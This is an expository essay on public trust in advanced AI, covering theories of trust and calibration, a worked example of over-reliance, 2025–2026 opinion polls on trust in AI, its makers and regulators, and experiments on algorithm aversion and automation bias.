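# Public trust in advanced AI and the role of verifiable safety evidence

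## What it means to trust an AI system, and when trust is warranted

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the public's willingness to depend on AI systems, and on the companies and public bodies responsible for them, where a failure would do harm. Research on the subject began well before chatbots, with studies of trust between colleagues and of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators deciding how far to rely on automatic equipment. It now extends to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few people can examine these models, and even fewer can examine the companies. One proposed remedy is verifiable safety evidence, which is evidence for a safety claim that outsiders can check without relying on the developer's word. The claim might be that a model refuses to help make a weapon, or that the company ran the tests it describes.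 Whether such evidence would improve public trust depends on what trust is and, therefore, what would count as improving it.

### Two definitions of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees, defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another", on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The last condition is hard to reconcile with any plan to build trust by verification, and some hold that checking someone is the opposite of trusting them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, but not every risk involves trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because no other party is involved. Predictability is not enough for trust either.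 Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, but they do not trust the boss and keep bad news to themselves.

Mayer and colleagues argued that people trust someone on three grounds. Ability is skill within some domain, benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster apart from any profit in it, and integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to a junior colleague might still use that colleague's confession of a mistake to the company's advantage. Because ability is specific to a domain, Mayer and colleagues considered the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete without "to do what?" They also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, since people can hear about it from third parties but learn about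 benevolence only through direct dealings. Most people will never deal directly with the staff of an AI company, so their trust in it would depend for a long time on what others report about its integrity.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea of trust to machines. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. They called trust an attitude because what people do with a machine also depends on their workload and their confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator who trusts a controller may have no time to switch it on.

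Lee and See also translated the three grounds into terms that fit equipment. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. In studies of personal relationships, understanding motives steadied trust more than a record of reliable behaviour did. Trust between people usually starts with observed reliability and ends in something like faith, but the order can differ. In an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), which Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith and only later came to judge its predictability. A developer's own account of its product may therefore produce trust before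 the user has any evidence.

The two definitions differ on whether trust is an intention or an attitude, but both distinguish it from the act of taking a risk. Trust is therefore a willingness to depend on a person, an organisation or a system when being let down would cause harm, and someone can have that willingness without acting on it.

### Trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make something deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting the ship's automated navigation system after it malfunctioned. They did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their trust was no indication that the system still deserved it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between actual and perceived trustworthiness in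 AI and points out that users of an opaque system can rely only on their perceptions.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, and it can occur without trust. For example, an insurance clerk whose employer has built an AI system into the handling of every claim might think the system is error-prone but still copy its recommendations into the files to meet deadlines. Usage statistics cannot distinguish this clerk from an enthusiastic user. Mayer and colleagues described the same pattern among coworkers, who may cooperate without trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because they have no alternative.

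De Almeida and colleagues measure acceptance as a person's intention to use a system, and they note that trust does not automatically produce it. The difficult case is someone who never gets to accept or refuse a system. For example, a bank may score a loan application with an AI system that the applicant has never heard of, even though the applicant has a good deal to lose. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public is usually in this position, subject to AI more than using it. If they are right, public distrust will not reduce sales and will put little pressure on companies to do better. Wide use of AI also does not show that the public trusts it.

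### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition. That leaves open whether a person can trust a machine at all, and many philosophers say people can only rely on machines. A climber relies on a belay rope and a sleeper on an alarm clock (*Honesty and Its Limits*, 2026), whereas trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what that factor is. For Annette Baier (1986), it was the other party's goodwill, as distinct from their dependable habits. Russell Hardin (2002) required a belief that the trusted person's interests include one's own. Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies both views and concludes that patients cannot trust an AI system in the way they trust a clinician, because the system has no goodwill toward them and no motive to act in their interests.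 Some critics call talk of trusting artefacts a category mistake. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds the practical worry that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to think of software as a kind of person.

Those who think trust is possible have several replies. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) argue that "reliance" poorly describes people's attitude to AI systems because people attribute intentions to them, whereas nobody feels betrayed by a broken stool because nobody thought it had intentions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses "trust" broadly, partly because everyday speech does, but acknowledges the danger of humanising the technology. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. The philosophers Simion and Kelp go further, arguing that a tool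 can itself have the kind of obligations that ground trustworthiness. *Honesty and Its Limits* is sceptical of that claim, but allows that standards of honesty apply to an AI system whose makers treat it as a fit object of trust.

Experiments can show how people trust machines, though not whether the machines deserve that trust. In a study reviewed by Lee and See, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump. Some participants believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. People who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this concern had no such effect on delegation to the machine. Participants' trust in their partner predicted delegation to the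 machine better than delegation to the supposed human. Trust therefore guides how people use machines, but without the mutual awareness that shapes trust between people.

People's habit of attributing intentions to software doesn't give Jacovi and colleagues enough support for their argument, because it shows how users feel about software, and the philosophers object that this feeling is misplaced. On either view, people can still be willing to depend on something that could do harm, and that willingness can be well or badly founded. The philosophers' stricter view matters because, if an AI system has no goodwill, benevolence and much of integrity can belong only to the people who build and run it. Lee and See similarly write that automation lacks intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. A model's test results can provide evidence of its ability, but they cannot establish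 whether the company would withdraw a profitable model that failed the tests.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named two opposite failures of trust. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. For example, pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. Disuse is the neglect of automation, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. False alarms commonly cause disuse, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds in one of every hundred normal hours. Over a thousand hours, the alarm will sound about eleven times,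 and ten of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to a bad design. Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

Lee and See connected these failures to trust through the idea of calibration, the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how much they should. Too much trust for a system's capability leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. In a single decision, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same person can make both errors with the same system.

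Lee and See wanted good trust to have resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution means that a large change in capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust, and specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the whole machine. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. In one study of automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

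### Warranted trust

Trust can also match capability by coincidence, and Jacovi and colleagues built their account to exclude such cases. They begin with what they call contractual trust, the belief that an AI model will keep to some explicit or implied contract, such as giving correct answers, not discriminating by race, or keeping data private. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same person can trust a system under one contract and distrust it under another. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusted a word processor with simple documents and was equally sure it would crash on long ones. A general statement that people "trust AI" does not specify which contract they expect it to keep.

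Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's capability would change the trust too. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and capable models often go together, since well-funded projects can afford both. But if someone secretly degraded the model and left the interface alone, this user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment that measures trust, handicaps or improves the model, and then measures trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and they consider warranted distrust desirable because it lets people use a flawed system for the things it does well.

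Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. The first kind of trust, which they call intrinsic, requires the user to understand how the system reasons and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning looks like. A layperson has no such idea about an expert task, however simple the explanation. The second kind, extrinsic trust, rests on the system's behaviour, as shown by test sets, data from real use, or expert opinion. It is in effect trust in the evaluation, so it is only as good as the evaluation. The ideal is a test that a model can pass only if it can do what it is trusted to do. Jacovi and colleagues add that choosing which expert to believe is a matter of trust between people, which their account of trust in machines does not cover. This is a large omission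 for public trust in advanced AI, because nearly all of the public's evidence will come through experts.

### A case in which more reliance produces worse decisions

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either follows it or chooses the opposite, so rejecting a wrong answer gives a correct decision. The company then introduces a new interface without changing the model.

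| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| All answers followed (of 100) | 84 | 93 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 3 = 79 |

The user now follows nine more answers. Four of them are right, which reduces underreliance from 8 cases to 4, but five are wrong, which raises overreliance from 12 cases to 17. The user therefore makes one fewer correct decision overall. A survey of trust would probably still show an improvement, as would the company's usage figures.

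If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right answers that the user follows, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the user follows, then the share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). With *p* at 0.8, each percentage point added to *a* offsets up to four points added to *b*. The new interface raises *a* by 5 points, from 90 to 95 percent, which would offset a rise of up to 20 points in *b*. But *b* rises by 25 points, from 60 to 85 percent, so users make fewer correct decisions overall. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Where rejecting a correct warning is far worse than obeying a false one, the new interface might still be the better choice.

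Matching how often users follow the AI to how often it is right would not solve the problem. A user who followed 80 answers out of 100, chosen without knowing which were right, would on average follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and would make 68 correct decisions. Following every answer would give 80. To do better than the AI alone, the user must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the user in the table never manages to do. They only equal the AI with the old interface and do worse than it with the new one. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues take trust in a model's correctness to depend on whether the user can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

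If the user followed more answers because they trusted the model more, the added trust was unwarranted, since the model had not changed. The same holds for the public, except that members of the public seldom learn afterwards which answers were wrong.

### The argument for verifiable safety evidence

Researchers can degrade a model in a laboratory and watch whether trust falls, but nobody can run that experiment on a whole population and a frontier developer. A society can instead set up a process that connects the real condition of a system to what people believe about it, so that a less safe system would lead to a worse published result, and a worse result to less trust. Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs something like this because people lack the expertise to assess individual AI systems, meet too many of them, and often do not know that they have met one. They propose a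 visible regulatory system with documentation that outsiders can audit.

They also describe a mechanism that could undermine the scheme. People trust a doctor in a white coat because they believe a working institution backs the doctor, and they do not examine its records. Public trust in AI might likewise depend on whether an inspector exists and hardly at all on what the inspector finds. If so, trust would fall little when a system failed inspection, and it would be no better founded than before when a system passed.

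The case for verifiable safety evidence therefore needs five premises, from which it would follow that such evidence makes public trust better founded:

1. The public cannot inspect advanced AI for itself.
2. Evidence can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.
3. Independent parties can check that evidence.
4. The result of the check can reach the public in a form that people can use.
5. Public trust will then follow the result, rising when it is good and falling when it is bad.

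## How far people trust AI, its makers and its regulators

Opinion polls are the main evidence of what the public trusts now, which matters if trust is to follow the results of safety checks. But a question about "AI" may make people think of a chatbot's answers, the technology as a whole, the companies that build it, the people who run those companies, or the government that regulates them. People trust these to very different degrees.

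### Trust in the answers

The share of Americans who trust the information AI gives them varies with the question. It is half in the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago; a fifth in the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and less than a tenth in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which the data organisation USAFacts funded.

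| Survey | What people rated | Clear trust | Middle answer | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, Nov 2025, 1,090 adults | How much they trust information provided by AI | 5% "a lot" | 45% "some" | 50% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 adults | How much of the time they can trust information generated by AI | 21% most or almost all of the time | 49% "only some of the time" | 27% |
| AP-NORC, July–Aug 2026, 1,036 adults | How confident they are that information from AI is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very | about 42%, including no answer | 49% |

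The NORC and Quinnipiac results differ mostly because the two pollsters classify the middle answer differently. NORC counts "some trust" as trust and reports 50 percent. Quinnipiac groups "only some of the time" with "hardly ever" and reports that 76 percent have low trust. Quinnipiac would have reported 70 percent trust if it had grouped answers as NORC did, and NORC would have reported 5 percent if it had used Quinnipiac's grouping. A change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference, since Quinnipiac's result had barely moved in a year.

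Trust in chatbots varies by topic. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults online in December 2025. Between 63 and 70 percent trusted the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38 percent did so for advice on personal relationships. On most topics, chatbots ranked below experts, online search, and friends and family, but above social media and traditional news. These figures are probably too high for Britain as a whole, because 59 percent of the sample had a degree and 89 percent rated their digital skills as good or very good.

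### Trust in the technology

People are more negative when asked about AI in general. In a February 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 58 percent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while 35 percent trusted it at least a fair amount (YouGov, 2026). In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has risen from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent, as Euronews (2026) reported in August.

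Concern about AI is a poor measure of distrust, though. In Enock and Margetts's British sample, 77 percent were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were concerned about the risks, so many people must have been both. Someone may also worry about AI's effect on jobs but still willingly rely on its answers.

### Trust in companies and their leaders

Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, June 2026) and found that 59 percent had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a project with Bentley University, covers businesses of every kind, including those that only use AI. It found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in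 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent.

The lowest figure comes from a survey funded by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It found in June 2026 that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The result reflects poorly on AI companies, including Anthropic, but it supports the Anthropic chief executive's call for stricter safeguards. A person could also consider a company able and honest and still not want it to have the power to make such decisions.

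Trust in individual executives is no higher. In the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had either no trust at all (45 percent) or "not so much" (29 percent) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the results for several of them. Alex Karp of Palantir did worst, with 81 percent choosing "don't trust", and 69 percent said the same of Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best,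 but only 35 percent trusted him. Some of these men are well known for their politics, so the answers may not be entirely about AI.

In Britain, about three in five people do not like the largest AI companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (October 2026). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

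### Trust in government as regulator

Americans have even less confidence in the government than in the companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. The overall change was small because two large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other.

| Little or no confidence in | Party (including leaners) | 2024 | 2026 |
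|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Partisans may trust a government more when their own party runs it, or they may be reacting to policy, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and Democrats are more likely to want regulation. The figures fit both explanations. Either way, many Americans would probably judge a government's verdict on an AI model partly by who was in office. Overall trust can stay stable even when partisans' trust shifts. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal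 government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in every year since 2023.

Demand for AI regulation is high despite low confidence in the regulator. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac finished polling two days before AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord at the White House, so its results do not reflect the public's response to the accord.

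The 86 percent is encouraging for advocates of verification, but respondents may disagree on who should do the checking, since "independent" could mean independent of the companies, of the government, or of both. The poll also did not make people choose between safety and other goals. Sixty-nine percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety.

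British attitudes seem to have been similar for some time. An older YouGov survey, *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, found that 18 percent of Britons thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly and 14 percent had confidence in present and future governments to regulate it. Even among the people most optimistic about AI, 58 percent lacked confidence in governments.

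### Why people use what they say they distrust

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent use them daily. Half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026. In the March poll, 51 percent of Americans used AI for research but only 21 percent trusted it most or almost all of the time, a contradiction that Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called "striking".

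The people who use AI and the people who distrust it are largely different people, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. In NORC's survey, 80 percent of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20 percent of those who never used it. Combined, NORC's figures for use and trust suggest that roughly three in ten adults neither used AI in their personal lives nor trusted it, and about one in five used it with little or no trust. The behavior of that second group, around a third of all users, still needs explaining. Trusting AI "only some of the time" is consistent with using it, if people use it for some things and check the rest.

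Convenience explains much of why people use chatbots they don't fully trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of all adults, or about three-fifths of chatbot users, say chatbots help their productivity, while 5 percent of adults say they hurt it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that people in six countries valued AI search answers for their speed. Many checked the answers against traditional sources when the subject was health or politics, but only a third consistently clicked through to the sources. Looking up a film's release date takes hardly any trust, because a wrong answer does little harm. Convenience is a weaker explanation for the 20 percent of Americans who ask chatbots for medical advice, unless most of them check what they are told.

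The evidence that people have no alternative is weaker. Half of American adults still use no chatbot, so it is possible to refuse. But 60 percent read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10 percent are not sure whether they do. Many of these people never chose to consult an AI system. Employers may also leave workers little choice, but Pew's figures do not separate the willing from the unwilling among the 38 percent of employed adults who use chatbots for work. People mind most when they have no choice at all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of US adults have used a major AI tool but are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

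A third possibility is that people trust AI tools but distrust their owners. Three of the American surveys used nearly the same scale, with "a lot" and "some" as the top two answers. Half of adults chose one of these answers when asked about trust in information from AI, compared with 27 percent for businesses' use of AI and 24 percent for the leaders of AI companies. The surveys had different pollsters and dates, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. British opinion of ChatGPT shows a similar split. On YouGov's brand scales in June 2026, where a score below zero means that unfavourable views outweigh favourable ones, ChatGPT scored 10.7 for general impression and 10.1 for whether people would recommend it, but −36.7 for reputation, which YouGov treats as a measure of trust. It scored −4.5 for quality, so some of its users seem to like a product whose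 accuracy they doubt. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,048 US adults in May, likewise found that people who viewed AI companies favourably did so mostly because their products were useful.

The Annenberg surveys suggest that the distrust of owners comes from concern about people's data. Among heavy users of AI, 72 percent expected it to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users. But 69 percent of heavy users and 68 percent of non-users expected a negative effect on privacy and data security. Regular use is associated with much more confidence in what AI can do, but with no more confidence about what will happen to people's data, which depends on the company. A published test of a model's accuracy would not address that concern about data.

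### Why trust is higher in many emerging economies

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the largest international comparison, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne produced it with KPMG, a consulting firm that helped fund the study and sells advice on AI. Sixty-six percent of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. The share willing to trust it was 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones.

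Other surveys show a similar divide. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using Ipsos polls, found that 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. The 2026 edition found that 31 percent of people in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent.

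Gillespie and colleagues point to experience and benefit as explanations. People in emerging economies were more likely to have had some AI training (50 percent, against 32 percent in advanced economies) and to report benefits from AI (82 against 65 percent). Where doctors, tutors and lawyers are scarce, a fallible chatbot may be the best option available, so it makes sense to accept more risk. Younger populations are a less convincing explanation, because young adults in the United States use AI the most and are also the most pessimistic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of those under 30 expect it to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over.

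Part of the difference may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos warns that its online samples in many emerging economies are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In NORC's American data, trust in information from AI rises from 41 percent among people with a high school education or less to 61 percent among graduates, and from 35 percent in the poorest households to 58 percent in the richest. If the same pattern holds in India or Nigeria, online surveys there will overstate public trust. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, and in some it is unwise to criticise the government. The divide is probably real, but these problems make its size uncertain.

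### What the polls cannot show

NORC concludes that use and trust reinforce each other and that familiarity appears to build confidence. Its survey can't establish this, because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it. Trends over time also count against the simple claim that trust rises as more people use AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in Pew's surveys. Over roughly the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in Quinnipiac's, and trust in businesses fell slightly in Gallup's. Familiarity may still make individual users more trusting while news about layoffs, data centres or security breaches lowers trust for everyone, but polls like these can't separate the two effects.

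Individual answers are also less settled than the totals suggest. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The overall share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Many people had become more or less pessimistic, or had no firm opinion to begin with. Vague questions probably make this worse. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), put to Americans in November, leaves respondents to decide what the leaders should be trusted to do. Generation Lab asked young Americans a more specific question, which was whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI.

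Polls also do not record what people do with a particular AI answer. Many people may find such answers hard to check, whether or not they say they trust AI. In the AP-NORC survey, only 20 percent of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

The main limitation of polls is that they measure trust but not trustworthiness, so they cannot show whether trust is too high or too low. The 49 percent of Americans who trust AI's information "only some of the time" may be better calibrated than the 3 percent who trust it almost always. The 74 percent who distrust AI leaders may also be well calibrated, and a company that treated that number as a problem to fix would be assuming that it deserved more trust.

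## How successes, failures and safety records change trust

In experiments, unlike in polls, researchers know how well the system works and can watch trust change as people learn what it can do. Driverless cars allow a similar test outside the laboratory because they have a long public safety record and years of survey data. Both kinds of evidence help test the assumption that public trust will follow the results of safety checks.

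### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants on how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read the details of real applicants and estimated the class percentile each had gone on to reach. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were. A second group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

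The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the group that had seen nothing and 2.49 in the group that had seen its results. Participants who saw their own errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves. The pattern was the same in two of the other studies, which asked people to rank American states by airline passengers. People made almost twice as much error as the model on that task. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters in practice saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even these participants chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

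The result also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride does not fully explain it. In the first study the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected a sophisticated tool to do better had good reason to lose some confidence in it. The mistake was to switch to a forecaster that missed by 27. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

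### When people prefer algorithms

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice on tasks such as guessing a person's weight from a photograph or predicting the popularity of songs. Participants moved their estimates further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made the forecasters' estimates less accurate.

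People seem to begin with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors, which would reconcile the two sets of findings. Participants in the Logg experiments had not watched the algorithm fail. In the Dietvorst studies, people who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

Trust also depends on the type of task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. For example, they preferred AI for fraud detection, which meets both conditions, but a human for therapy, which does not. A good accuracy score would address only the first of these conditions, so a patient might accept that an AI system diagnoses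 well on average and still doubt that it would notice what is unusual about them.

### Early errors, easy errors and complacency

The timing of an error affects how much trust users lose. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that experts who met a system's errors early formed a lasting bad impression, while experts who first saw it succeed adjusted their trust more flexibly afterwards. Novices relied on the system too much because they could not recognise its errors, and most of the public is in the same position with advanced AI.

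Errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with help from an automated aid. When the aid missed easy targets, participants also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and their overall performance suffered. Failure on easy tasks is a less reliable sign of a machine's overall ability than of a person's. Someone who fails at simple arithmetic is unlikely to be good at calculus, but a machine may fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at tasks they find hard.

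Trust also recovers slowly. When Lee and Moray (1992) introduced faults into a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust fell and then returned gradually over later trials. An explanation can speed up the recovery. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who had seen an automated aid make errors distrusted even a reliable one, unless they were told why it might err. But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. A company that explains a failure persuasively may therefore regain the public's trust without fixing the problem.

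Long success causes automation bias, in which people stop looking for their own evidence and rely on the system's output instead. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that, in a monitoring task, people with a highly reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people working alone when the aid erred. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* also missed what their automated system did not report, until the ship ran aground. Better systems make this problem harder to solve, because a user who sees one error a year gets almost no practice in catching errors and has little reason to keep trying.

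### Published figures and personal experience

A published safety result gives people information before they have any experience of their own. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how stated accuracy and observed accuracy interact. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers told them how accurate the model had been on earlier data and later showed them its accuracy in use. Both figures affected how much people said they trusted the model and how often they changed their answers to match it, and the influence of the stated figure depended on the accuracy they observed. Experience can therefore correct a misleading claim about everyday accuracy, but not one about rare disasters, which almost no user will observe.

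Performance figures also influence people who judge a system as citizens without using it. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) report a conjoint experiment in which about 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of decision-makers for bank loans or pretrial release. Each profile gave the type of decision-maker (human or algorithm), the resulting rate of loan default or crime, and the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly turned down white and minority applicants or wrongly detained white and minority defendants. These features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate the influence of each.

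When performance was equal, respondents preferred humans on average. This preference came from a large group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of roughly equal size believed the reverse and favored algorithms, though a little less strongly. Performance mattered to both groups, and people gave each figure about the same weight whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm. Fairness affected their choices but was not a high priority.

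The absence of a double standard is encouraging for advocates of safety evidence, but it seems to conflict with the Dietvorst results. The difference may be that respondents read summary figures and did not see individual mistakes. People can easily compare two error rates in a table, but seeing a machine make a single vivid error does not prompt them to compare. The experiment also removed most of the difficulties that a real safety result would face, because respondents had the figures in front of them, both options had the same kinds of figures, and no company had an interest in the answer.

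### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imagined news items about a nearby nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news had more effect than good news. One reason is that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident, while safe operation consists of nothing happening. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust can sustain itself, because people who avoid a technology never have the experiences that might change their minds.

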